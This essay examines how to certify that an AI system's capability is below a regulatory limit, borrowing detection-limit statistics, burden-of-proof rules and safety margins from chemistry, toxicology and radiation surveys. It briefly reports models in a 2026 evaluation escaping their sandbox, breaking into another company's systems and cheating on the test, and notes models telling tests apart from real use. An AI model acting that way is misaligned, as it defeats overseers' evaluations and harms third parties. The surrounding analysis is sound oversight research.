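# Certifying that an AI capability is below a limit: what detection limits and safety factors in other fields can teach

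## What a claim of "below the limit" has to establish

Many hazards have a legal limit. Water companies may supply drinking water only if the arsenic in it stays under a maximum, and nuclear plants may store uranium only in arrangements that cannot start a chain reaction. Someone has to sign a statement that the hazard is below the limit, and needs grounds for signing it. Regulators and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to need similar statements about capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do, such as breaking into computer networks or carrying out AI research without human help. The limit is the level of a capability that the system must not exceed. The certifier, who may be a public official, an outside auditor or a member of the developer's staff, has to decide whether to declare a particular system below that limit.

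Analytical chemists, toxicologists, nuclear engineers and structural engineers have made "below the limit" claims for decades. Their rules for negative results, margins and the burden of proof are the obvious place to look for a method.

### Where the need comes from

Some proposals would restrict AI systems according to what they can do. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and says the worst risks come from systems that have all three. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in his sense but not general, while a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow.

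Aguirre's proposed rules tighten with the number of properties. A developer could train a system that is strong in one of them without any formality, but would have to register a system strong in two. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan in advance. He would prohibit only models above a cap on computing, set at 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations per second in use. He would also impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on systems that combine the three properties, with "safe harbours" for systems that are weak, narrow or passive. To claim a safe harbour, the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to an agency or an accredited auditor. "Weak", "narrow" and "passive" are all claims that something is below a limit, and under this scheme they would be worth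 a lot of money to developers.

A cap on computing is much easier to check than a limit on capability, but Aguirre concedes that computing is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He cites a finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, a fixed cap would soon allow the systems it was meant to prevent.

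Sanders and Casar, both members of the United States Congress, propose in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* to ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, along with systems that someone could easily modify to do so. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a reckless breach of certain provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison, and both the House and Senate bills are still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the measure is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Any law of this type would require someone to determine whether a system is below the limit.

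Developers have set their own limits in safety frameworks, documents that describe how a company will manage risks as its models improve. Many of these frameworks contain capability thresholds at which the company promises further precautions. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A company that releases a model without the further precautions is in effect claiming that the model is below the threshold.

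### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks used to find out what an AI system can do. The tasks may be exam questions, faulty software to repair, or a practice network to break into. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) broke the design of many evaluations into parts. They separate the capability of interest from the task that stands in for it, and the criteria for a good answer from the metric that turns answers into a score. An evaluator who confuses the criteria with the metric cannot ask whether the metric is suitable. Their description of the system under test covers its name and version, its settings, its tools, and how much text or how many queries it is allowed.

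Those details belong in the description because the score depends on them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time, the user's expertise and the scaffold (the software around a model that lets it work through a task in steps). Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a system's best performance, through prompting, tools, training and computing time. A model that fails a programming task when it has to answer in one go may succeed if evaluators let it run the program, read the error message and try again. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines a system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions. On that definition, a certifier who wants to say what a system cannot do must also say how close to ideal the test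 conditions were.

A model's ability to do a task differs from its tendency to do it. Developers train most commercial models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and an evaluator who counts only completed tasks will score a refusal as a failure, even though the refusal is evidence about tendency. A user who finds a wording that gets past the refusal can use the model's full ability, and so can anyone who downloads the model and retrains it. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any removable guardrail from a widely available model.

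CSIS draws the same distinction in terms of risk. An obedient model can be dangerous because it helps a malicious user, and a model that departs from its developer's intentions can be harmless because it can't do much. The two risks can also occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A certificate that a capability is below a limit is only about what the model can do, so a record of good behaviour does not support it.

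### The parts of a certificate

A laboratory certificate that the arsenic in well water is below the limit has five parts. The quantity is the mass of arsenic in a litre of water. The limit is 10 micrograms per litre in both the European Union and the United States. The test is a procedure for drawing a sample and measuring it. The decision rule specifies which readings pass and how much to allow for measurement error. The period of validity determines when the well must be sampled again. An AI certificate needs the same five parts, but most of them are harder to supply.

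Chemists can easily define the quantity they are measuring, since arsenic is the same substance in every well. General intelligence is harder to define. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that AI models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letters in a word, and that with such uneven progress, there is no clear point at which AI becomes AGI. It recommends basing policy on specific high-stakes capabilities instead, such as fully autonomous AI research. This is sound advice for a certifier, because evaluators can write tasks for one named capability.

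*The Loss of Control Playbook* reports that even people who agree on a capability disagree about which sub-capabilities it contains. It adds that thresholds for single capabilities do not usually account for combinations, so a system might stay under two separate limits and still be dangerous because it has some of both abilities. CSIS argues that the same model creates very different levels of risk when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state programme that already has its own laboratories. A complete statement of what is being limited therefore names the capability, the harm it could lead to and the kind of user.

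Small differences in wording can greatly change which systems a limit covers. Sanders and Casar's summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance, whereas The Standard describes the bill as covering systems that surpass it. A system that only equals human performance would be covered under the first version but not the second. Companies' thresholds have had other problems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* quotes two from 2025, both about automating AI research. Anthropic's was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". An evaluator can begin to test for that by collecting samples of such a researcher's work. Google DeepMind's applied to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with a substantial speed-up as the result. Read literally, this threshold is met only after the speed-up has happened, so a test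 before release could at best predict it.

The wording must also specify which versions of the system the limit applies to. Sanders and Casar include what someone could easily modify a system to do, and Aguirre requires "passive" systems to remain passive "even under modest modification". Under either wording, the certifier must test modified versions as well as the one on sale, but neither specifies how much modification the tests should cover.

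The certifier should describe the test, including the elicitation, in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it. The decision rule then turns the test result into a yes or a no, which can be wrong in two ways. A false clearance is a decision that a capability is below the limit when it is above it, and a false alarm is the reverse. With a given test, a stricter rule produces fewer false clearances but more false alarms, and only a better test can reduce both. The certifier should fix the rule before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to find reasons to discount a worrying score.

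The certificate covers one version of a system with particular tools and settings, so it should lapse when any of these changes materially, even if its expiry date has not passed. CSIS recommends that government agencies that buy advanced systems require reassessment after material changes in performance.

### Three gaps between the test and the claim

Even when a certificate has all five parts, the certifier must infer what the system can do in the world from the evaluators' observations of some attempts at some tasks on some days. Three gaps separate those observations from that conclusion, and every field that certifies hazards has to deal with them.

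The first is error in the test itself, some of which is due to chance. An evaluator who makes only five attempts has about a 59 per cent chance of recording no success from a system that succeeds one time in ten on average. Repeating the test reduces this error, but it does not reduce error from faulty construction, such as a grading program that rejects correct answers.

Test conditions also differ from real use, because evaluators cannot safely reproduce a classified network or a weapons laboratory and have to use substitutes. Tests with substitutes can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do in practice. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts who used an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025,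 researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage task. Anyone who relied on the written test would have overestimated the practical help those models gave, although the laboratory result does not show that the effect was zero and does not cover later models. Underestimating ability is the greater worry for a certifier. Real attackers may have more time, better tools or more skill than the evaluators did. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is one reason to treat a test result as a lower bound on ability.

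The third gap is that an AI model can become more capable after the test. This is more like the arsenic in a water sample becoming more poisonous than like the well becoming polluted after the laboratory's visit. Bengio and colleagues find that gains in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, which include refining it for specific tasks and giving it more computing power while it answers. A model that was below the limit in March may be above it in September because somebody has built better software around it, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

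More than 100 researchers, developers and officials from 13 countries contributed to a joint statement on AI safety research after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They judged that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour in a general-purpose system. This is an expert opinion about a young science, and it does not mean that any particular system has the capability in question. For a narrow program like AlphaFold, a certifier can make much of the case by pointing out that it produces only protein structures. That argument is not available for a general-purpose system, so a certifier whose tests found nothing needs a further argument before claiming that a capability is below the limit.

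### Four fields that have done this before

Analytical chemists often measure substances at concentrations close to the lowest their instruments can register. They have worked out in detail what a test can detect and what a laboratory may report when it finds nothing.

Toxicologists estimate how much of a chemical people can take in without harm, traditionally from experiments on animals. They have developed the step from test to real use furthest, dividing the tested dose by a safety factor to allow for what the experiment did not cover.

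Nuclear criticality safety is the branch of engineering that aims to prevent accidental chain reactions in uranium, plutonium and similar materials. Its practitioners usually rely on calculation. They have the most careful methods for checking predictions against experiments and for setting a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the accepted value and the value at which harm begins.

Structural engineers have to make buildings and bridges stronger than the loads on them without knowing either the strength or the loads exactly. They have gone furthest in working out how large the safety margin should be from measured variation in factors such as materials, wind and traffic.

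## Deciding who has to prove what

A test can be inconclusive, so somebody has to decide in advance what happens if it is. Statisticians do this by choosing a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data refute it. This choice, which can matter more than the measurements, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to reject the null hypothesis.

### One result, two decisions

Suppose a regulator requires a model's success rate on a set of network break-in tasks to be under 5 per cent. Evaluators make 20 attempts, and the model fails every time. A model with a true success rate of exactly 5 per cent, which is just too high, would also fail all 20 attempts 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

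A certifier who presumes that the model is below the limit will clear it, because 20 failures in 20 attempts are no evidence that it is above. A certifier who presumes that the model is above the limit will clear it only if a model at the limit would be unlikely to fail 20 times in a row. By a common convention, "unlikely" means no more than 5 per cent of the time. A model at the limit would fail all 20 attempts 36 per cent of the time, so the second certifier does not clear the model.

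| | Presumed below the limit | Presumed above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Success rate is under 5% | Success rate is 5% or more |
| Result that would refute it | At least 4 successes in 20 | None possible in 20 attempts |
| Decision after 20 failures | Clear the model | Do not clear the model |
| Chance of clearing a model that succeeds 20% of the time | 41% | 0% |

The first certifier keeps false alarms rare but does not control false clearances, so even a model that succeeds one time in five has a 41 per cent chance of passing. The second certifier controls false clearances, but with only 20 attempts no model can pass, however weak it is, because even 20 failures in a row are too likely to be luck. A model would need to fail 59 times in a row to pass.

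The presumption also affects how much testing a developer wants. A developer seeking clearance benefits from a short, weak test if the certifier presumes the model is safe, but has a reason to pay for more attempts if the certifier presumes it is above the limit. With 59 attempts and no successes allowed, a model with a true success rate of 1 per cent would fail certification 45 per cent of the time. With 93 attempts, the certifier can allow one success without raising the risk of a false clearance above 5 per cent, and the same model would fail only 24 per cent of the time.

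### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Researchers can presume safety without meaning to, because the usual null hypothesis is that there is no effect. In a hypothetical trial, 20 novices attempt a laboratory task with an AI model's help and 20 attempt it without. Five succeed with the model and two without it, a difference of 15 percentage points. Chance could easily produce that difference in such small groups, so the researchers would report no statistically significant effect. But the 90 per cent confidence interval, a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −4 to +34 points. The result fits both a useless model and one that makes a novice several times as likely to succeed.

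A document from U.S. Navy Marine Species Monitoring criticises this mistake in work on whether sonar is linked to strandings of marine animals. The analysts guarded against finding a link that did not exist, but ignored the probability of missing a real one.

Equivalence testing reverses the usual null hypothesis. Researchers first choose the largest difference they would accept, then presume that the true difference is at least that large. They declare the two things equivalent only if the data refute that presumption. Drug regulators apply this method to generic medicines. The maker has to show that the average amount of the drug reaching the bloodstream is between 80 and 125 per cent of the amount from the original product. That takes two tests, one to rule out too little of the drug and one to rule out too much, each with a 5 per cent error rate. In practice, the statistician checks that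 the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between the two bounds.

A certifier of AI capabilities needs only the test against "too much", because it doesn't matter if a model is less useful to attackers than expected. If regulators would accept at most a 10-point increase in novices' success rate, the small trial would not clear the model, because the interval extends to 34 points. Suppose a much larger trial has 2,000 novices in each group, and 14 per cent succeed with the model compared with 10 per cent without it. The effect is statistically significant, but the model passes because the whole interval, from about 2 to 6 points, is below the 10-point limit.

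The result then depends heavily on how the 10-point bound was chosen. A developer who could choose the bound after seeing the results could make almost any model pass, so regulators should base it on the harm they want to prevent and set it before the trial.

### How surveyors of contaminated land choose

When a company closes a plant that handled radioactive material, it has to show that the land and buildings are clean enough for others to use. EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026), a joint guide from the US agencies involved, describes the necessary surveys. Surveyors divide the site into survey units and compare each unit's average contamination with a limit called the release criterion. The null hypothesis is that the unit exceeds the criterion in Scenario A and that it complies in Scenario B.

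A Type I error means rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, so it is a false clearance in Scenario A and a false alarm in Scenario B. If an evaluator promises a Type I error rate of 5 per cent, readers can't tell what that means for safety until they know the null hypothesis.

EPA asks planners to decide which error would have worse consequences near the limit before they choose the null hypothesis. Scenario A is the normal choice. EPA's *MARSSIM, Revision 1* (2000) explains that the agency chose this null hypothesis to protect human health and the environment, and to match existing methods of showing compliance.

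EPA warns that under Scenario A, many units of land that are only slightly below the limit will fail unless surveyors take a large number of measurements. The owner has to pay either for more sampling or for cleaning up land that is already clean enough.

The amount of sampling the owner needs depends mainly on the ratio Δ/σ. In Scenario A, Δ is the gap between the limit and a cautious estimate of the remaining contamination, and σ is the standard deviation of the measurements. A gap of more than three standard deviations is generally easy to detect, and a gap of less than one is difficult. If the limit is close to zero, there is almost no room for a gap, and the number of measurements needed becomes impossibly large.

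Scenario B exists mainly for that case. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual, Revision 2* (2022), which reviewed a draft of the current manual, supported using Scenario B only where Scenario A is not feasible, such as when the limit is near zero or the substance also occurs naturally at levels that vary a lot across the area. The board pointed out that changing the null hypothesis does not by itself reduce the number of measurements. To take fewer measurements, surveyors must also widen the gap they are trying to detect and accept that they may miss smaller amounts.

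The EPA Science Advisory Board attached the condition that when a survey under Scenario B finds nothing, the surveyors must calculate its power, meaning the probability that the survey as carried out would have caught a unit that should have failed. A survey with too few measurements will often fail to refute its null hypothesis. That mistake keeps a clean site closed under Scenario A but opens a contaminated one under Scenario B. EPA (2015) gives the same warning about materials and equipment. The board wanted the calculation to avoid an "owner-friendly" bias, and it held that the burden of proof stays on the manual's user even when the null hypothesis is that the site is clean.

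AI evaluators could adopt this condition straight away. Anyone who reports that a model showed no sign of a dangerous capability should also report how likely the evaluation was to catch a model that had it. In the example of 20 attempts, a certifier who presumed the model was safe would have to report a 41 per cent chance of clearing a model that succeeds one time in five.

Choosing how much proof to demand is separate from choosing who must supply it. EPA notes that radiation specialists treat health risk as proportional to dose, so land where the dose is 10 per cent over the limit carries about 10 per cent more risk. A fairly high chance of error at the limit may be acceptable in that case, as long as larger excesses are much less likely to be missed. Where harm begins suddenly at a threshold, EPA recommends a low error rate. Some dangerous capabilities seem closer to having such a threshold.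 A model that can complete nine of the ten steps in an attack may be of little use to a novice who cannot do the tenth, so a small improvement could make a large difference.

The burden of proof also depends on what people already know about a site. In EPA's 2000 edition, areas with no reasonable potential for contamination need no further evidence. Areas with some potential start in the strictest class, on the assumption that none of the necessary information is available, and move to a less strict one only when the owner has information to justify it. If the limit were on breaking into networks, a protein-prediction program such as AlphaFold would need no further evidence, while a new general-purpose model would start in the strictest class.

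### Additives, uranium and supplements

Congress put the burden of proof on the seller in the Food Additives Amendment of 1958. A manufacturer that wants to use a new additive has to petition the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with evidence of its safety, and may not sell food containing it until the agency approves. The standard is "reasonable certainty of no harm", which the FDA defines in its regulations as a reasonable certainty among competent scientists that the substance is not harmful under its intended conditions of use. The FDA adds that nobody can establish with complete certainty that any substance is absolutely harmless. Ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe are exempt. This exemption weakened the burden of proof, because for decades companies could decide for themselves that an ingredient qualified and did not have to tell the FDA.

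Companies that process enriched uranium in the United States face a similar burden. Before starting, they have to show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that their processes will remain subcritical, meaning unable to sustain a chain reaction, in normal operation and in credible accidents. The analysis has to include a safety margin that the commission has approved. A company whose calculations are inconclusive has not met the requirement, even if nobody can show that its processes are dangerous.

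Congress made the opposite choice for dietary supplements in 1994. Manufacturers can sell most supplements without approval, and the government has to prove its case in full to remove one as unsafe. This can take years, as it did with ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss. The FDA proposed limits on the dose in 1997, then withdrew much of the proposal in 2000 after congressional auditors questioned the evidence behind it. The agency banned the products in 2004, and until then companies could keep selling them while their safety was uncertain. An appeals court upheld the ban in 2006.

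The reason for that arrangement was that many supplements have a long history of use, and few small sellers could afford the trials that drug makers carry out. A new AI model has no such history, and the companies that train the most capable models are large.

### The dispute over AI

Several proposals, Aguirre's among them, would make developers prove safety first. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors, argued that developers of the most advanced systems should have to demonstrate that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, partly because current tests can easily miss problems and governments might not build up enough expertise in time to find them. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can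 be done safely and strong public support.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, similarly argue that AI used in defence and other safety-critical systems must meet the risk thresholds that already apply there. They object mainly to AI companies setting their own thresholds. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper bound for the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people routinely accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and society should decide how much is acceptable. The paper's objection applies to any rule that only requires developers to prove safety, because a developer that also chooses the limit can choose one that is easy to meet.

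On the other side, Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* puts the burden of proof on people who warn of catastrophe. The article responds to an essay of 12 September 2026 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei warned that AI agents acting together might seize control of much of the internet in the next six to 12 months, using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The article accepts that such possibilities deserve serious investigation. But it objects that once human extinction enters a calculation, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable, even though the severity of an outcome is little indication of its probability.

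This is a fair point about policy. A government that slowed a whole industry because of a scenario, with no estimate of how likely it was, could impose large costs for nothing. But the article's main example supports the other side at least as well. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and the first test followed three years later. The people who wanted to build the bomb did that work before the test, without waiting for someone else to prove that the atmosphere would burn.

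Homeland Security News Wire also observes that most people cannot assess the most advanced AI systems and have to trust the developers. The article gives this as a reason for experts to be careful about what they claim. This dependence is also a reason to put the burden of proof on developers, because they have the models, test results and computing power, and an outsider may be unable to produce the evidence.

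The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different decisions. One is whether a danger is plausible enough to justify a limit, and the other is whether a particular system is below that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West, for example, call existential risk from AI speculative but still want developers to meet strict thresholds. The rules for contaminated land also separate the two decisions. Investigators need some reason to think that an area could be contaminated before it enters the scheme, and then the owner has to show that it is clean enough.

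For AI, it would make sense to ask those who want a limit to show that the capability is plausible and the harm serious, but not to prove that a given model has the capability. Breaking into computer networks is already plausible, since OpenAI's own models did it in July 2026. Taking over much of the internet is a far larger claim, and the Hugging Face attack does not establish it.

### Whether anyone can prove a negative

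Developers could object that this burden is impossible to meet, because nobody can prove that a system will never do something. They are right if the limit is "no capability under any conditions". The FDA concedes the same point about food additives, and surveyors cannot show that a field contains no contamination at all.

None of the schemes that put the burden on the operator requires that, however. A surveyor shows that average contamination is below a stated limit, with a stated probability of being wrong. An AI evaluator can do the same for a model's success rate. The 59 straight failures in the earlier example would support a claim that the model succeeds on those tasks less than 5 per cent of the time. The method used would wrongly clear a model at the limit no more than one time in 20. A lower limit requires more trials, and showing by the same method that the rate is below one in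 1,000 takes 2,995 failures in a row.

So an evaluator can prove that a rate is below a limit, but only for the kind of attempts that the sample represents. The statistical tests in EPA's 2000 edition assume that surveyors measure at random locations within a survey unit. Surveyors can do this because they have a map of the unit. An AI evaluator has no map of all the prompts, tools and supporting software that a determined user might try, so they cannot sample from them at random. Fifty-nine failures with one set of tools don't put an upper limit on how often the model would succeed with better ones.

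A plot of land can also pass on its average contamination and still contain a small, intensely contaminated patch, so for land in the strictest class, surveyors scan the whole surface as well as taking samples. Similarly, a model could succeed on only 2 per cent of break-in tasks overall and still defeat one common type of server every time. A limit on the average rate would miss this, so the certifier also needs to set limits for particular kinds of task and search for the kinds the model does best.

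The reply to the objection therefore holds for defined tasks and conditions, but it gets weaker as the claim expands towards everything anyone might do with the system. Even the best available test will leave some doubt. If the system is presumed to be above the limit, that doubt counts against the developer. Some companies have accepted this by applying stricter precautions when they could not rule out that a model was above the limit.

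## Finding out what a test can detect: analytical chemistry

If remaining doubt counts against the developer, everyone involved needs to know how much doubt a test leaves. Chemists find this out by running the test on samples whose contents they know.

### Currie's three levels

Chemists long disagreed about what a detection limit was. In 1968 Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards, collected eight definitions from the literature and applied them to one simple measurement. In that measurement, a detector that registers 10 per cent of radioactive decays counts a source for ten minutes, against a background of 20 counts a minute. The largest of the eight answers was nearly 1,000 times the smallest, according to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account of his paper by the bureau's successor, NIST.

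Part of the trouble was that chemists used the same terms for different quantities. Currie separated three of them:

- The critical level is the reading above which the chemist declares the substance detected.
- The detection limit is the smallest true amount that the test will detect with a stated high probability.
- The determination limit is the smallest true amount that the test can measure with a stated precision, for which Currie used an error of 10 per cent.

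All three depend mainly on the blank, a sample known to contain none of the substance. Blanks rarely read exactly zero, because of background radiation and traces of contamination in the glassware. Suppose a chemist has measured so many blanks that she knows their average precisely, and that individual readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 counts. She subtracts the average from every reading, so blanks now average zero. She accepts a 5 per cent chance of declaring a blank positive and a 5 per cent chance of missing an amount at the detection limit.

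Her critical level is 1.64 × 10 = 16.4 counts, because only 5 per cent of blanks will give a higher reading by chance. Her detection limit is 3.29 × 10 = 32.9 counts. Readings from samples with that true signal centre on 32.9, and only 5 per cent fall below 16.4. Her determination limit is 10 × 10 = 100 counts, where the standard deviation of 10 is a tenth of the signal.

| True signal (counts) | Chance that the chemist detects it |
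|---|---|
| 0 (a blank) | 5% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 16.4 (critical level) | 50% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 32.9 (detection limit) | 95% |

If a sample's true signal is exactly at the critical level, the chemist will fail to detect the substance half the time, because half of the readings will fall below that level.

Chemists often know the blank less precisely than this. If a chemist measures one blank alongside each sample and subtracts the blank reading from the sample reading, the errors in the two readings combine. The standard deviation of the difference is then 14.1 counts, and the three levels rise to 23.3, 46.5 and 141 counts, even though the instrument is the same.

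Chemists use the critical level to judge a particular reading, while the detection limit describes the test and can be calculated before anyone takes a sample. EPA's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2015), a chapter of a manual for radiochemists, warns that laboratories commonly confuse the two by comparing a result with the detection limit to decide whether the substance is present. In the example, a chemist who did this would ignore every reading between 16.4 and 32.9 counts, and would miss half of the samples whose true signal was 32.9. The true signal would have to reach 49.3 counts for her to detect it 95 per cent of the time.

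The critical level keeps false alarms rare but does not protect against false clearances, so certifying that an AI system is below a limit also requires the detection limit.

### How a laboratory works out its own figure

US laboratories that test discharges into rivers and lakes follow EPA's *Definition and Procedure for the Determination of the Method Detection Limit* (2016). Each laboratory prepares at least seven blanks and at least seven known positives, which are samples of clean water with a small, known amount of the substance added, typically two to ten times the expected detection limit. It prepares the samples on at least three dates, analyses them on at least three dates, and puts each one through every step used on real samples. It may leave out a result if it can document a gross failure, such as a cracked vial, but not merely because the result looks unusual.

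Suppose the results from the seven known positives have a standard deviation of 0.40 micrograms per litre. The laboratory multiplies this by 3.143, a figure from statistical tables that allows for the uncertainty of estimating a standard deviation from only seven results. This gives a detection limit of 1.26 micrograms per litre. With 100 results and the same standard deviation, the multiplier would fall to 2.365 and the detection limit to 0.95.

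The laboratory then makes a similar calculation from the blanks and adds their average. If the blanks average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.35, the result is 0.30 + 3.143 × 0.35 = 1.40. The laboratory has to use the larger of the two figures, so its method detection limit is 1.40 micrograms per litre.

EPA added the calculation from blanks in 2016. EPA's *Method Detection Limit*, a page of answers to laboratories' questions, explains that as detectors improve, contamination in the laboratory can matter more than the sensitivity of the instrument. The agency also objected that many laboratories ran the tests just after servicing the instrument, when all the replaceable parts were new, and so got a best-case figure. Laboratories now have to analyse at least two known positives on each instrument in every quarter in which they use the method, and recalculate the limit at least every 13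 months. If they alter the method in a way that could change its sensitivity, they have to start again.

The result is only an estimate. EPA lets a laboratory keep its old figure if the new one is between half and twice as large, provided that fewer than 3 per cent of blanks exceed the old figure. EPA's *Procedures for Detection and Quantitation* describes how the agency tested the earlier version of the procedure on two analytical methods, using data from three laboratories. The procedure is designed to give a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and an advisory committee would accept at most 3 per cent. The actual rate was above 3 per cent for both methods, so laboratories that followed the official procedure had overstated how well they could tell a real signal from a blank.

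Despite its name, EPA's method detection limit is a critical level in Currie's sense. DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup's *Detection and Quantitation* (2026), a fact sheet for managers of US military environmental projects, points out that a sample containing exactly this amount has a 50 per cent chance of going undetected. Laboratories working for the US military must also establish a higher figure, at which they would miss only 1 per cent of samples. In the example, the laboratory could not reliably detect 1.40 micrograms per litre, and the higher figure would be about 2.3 if the scatter stays at 0.40.

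### Blanks and known positives for an AI model

EPA's formula does not carry over directly to AI. The agency excludes tests that report only presence or absence, tests that count bacterial colonies, and any method for which nobody can prepare samples containing a known, low level of what it measures. Many capability evaluations report only whether the model completed a task, and models with a small, known amount of the capability are hard to find.

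Currie's definitions are more general than the formula. They depend only on the probability that the test will indicate a capability that is absent and the probability that it will miss one that is present at a given level. Evaluators can estimate both by running the whole evaluation on systems whose abilities they already know.

A blank could be an old, small model that clearly lacks the capability, or a program that submits random answers. In a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, the blank is the group without the model. If a blank succeeds, something is wrong with the test, such as questions that are easy to guess or a grading program that passes bad work.

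Known positives take more effort. Having skilled people complete the tasks with the same tools can show that the tasks are possible, but not that the evaluators know how to get a model to perform at its best. To test that, a developer could train a copy of a model until it succeeds at a modest, known rate, then include it among the models under test without telling the evaluators which one it is. There are no certified reference models to buy, so evaluators would have to make and check their own.

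The known positive should be only slightly above the limit. An evaluation that flags the best hacking model may still miss one that is just good enough to be dangerous, just as a smoke alarm that detects a burning sofa may miss a smouldering cable.

The known positive should also get the same prompts, tools, time and grading as the model under test. If engineers spend a week finding the best way to prompt the known positive but only an afternoon on a new model, they have measured the test's sensitivity with a week's work rather than an afternoon's. The laboratories that tested their instruments just after a service made a similar mistake. The DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup treats sensitivity as depending on the substance, the type of sample, the method and the laboratory together, and notes that even two "identical" instruments may differ. Evaluators should likewise recheck a test's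 sensitivity when they switch to a new scaffold or kind of task.

Evaluators can use results from blanks to apply Currie's definitions to a count of successes. Suppose blanks succeed on 2 per cent of attempts at a set of break-in tasks, because of lucky guesses and grading errors. In 60 attempts, a blank would have at least three successes about 12 per cent of the time, and at least four about 3 per cent of the time. To keep false alarms under 5 per cent, the evaluators would set the critical level at four successes. A model would then need a true success rate of about 12 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching that level and being detected.

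That evaluation is far too weak if the limit is a 5 per cent success rate, because it would detect a model at the limit only 35 per cent of the time. The evaluators could go back to the stricter rule of requiring 59 failures in a row, but even a blank would fail it about 70 per cent of the time. They would do better to run more attempts. With 450 attempts and a critical level of 15 successes, they would detect a model at the limit 96 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm on fewer than 5 per cent of blanks. Fixing the grading program would also help, because fewer accidental successes would allow a lower critical level.

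These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts at the same few tasks add much less information than attempts at new ones, so 450 attempts at ten tasks would not give the sensitivity calculated here.

### Keeping the limit inside the test's range

Chemists try to use tests that can measure well below the level at which they have to act (the action level). The DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup advises that a laboratory's determination limit should be between a tenth and a third of the action level. In its example, the critical level is 2, the detection limit 4, the determination limit 10 and the action level 30.

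If a laboratory can't achieve this, the fact sheet gives project managers four options: improve the method, find a better laboratory or method, raise the action level, or discuss how the lack of sensitivity will affect their decisions and reconsider what data they need. Raising the limit to suit the test would be the easiest option for an AI developer, which is another reason not to let developers set their own limits.

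*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) was an early attempt to calculate what happens when AI tests do not cover the range around a limit. Its model places every system on a single scale of danger, here from 0 to 10. Tests at each level have a sensitivity, the rate at which they reveal that a system has reached that level. Evaluators use the highest level they detect as their estimate, so the estimate is a lower bound. They miss a system above the limit with probability e^(−A), where A is the sensitivity summed over the scale between the limit and the system's true level.

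Suppose the limit is 5, the system is at 10, and the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout. A is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the evaluators miss the system about 8 per cent of the time. If they have few tests for the most dangerous abilities, so that the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, A drops to 0.9 and they miss it 41 per cent of the time. When Bova and colleagues also raised the limit into the poorly tested part of the scale, the chance of a miss rose above 80 per cent. Much better tests at lower levels did not help, because those tests cannot show that a system has passed a higher limit.

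The numbers are only illustrations. A single scale of danger is a large simplification, because an AI can be excellent at one part of an attack and poor at another. The mathematical model also assumes that tests never raise false alarms. But the main result does not depend on these details. Adding tests far below the limit improves the average quality of an evaluation without making it much better at helping the certifier decide whether the capability is below the limit.

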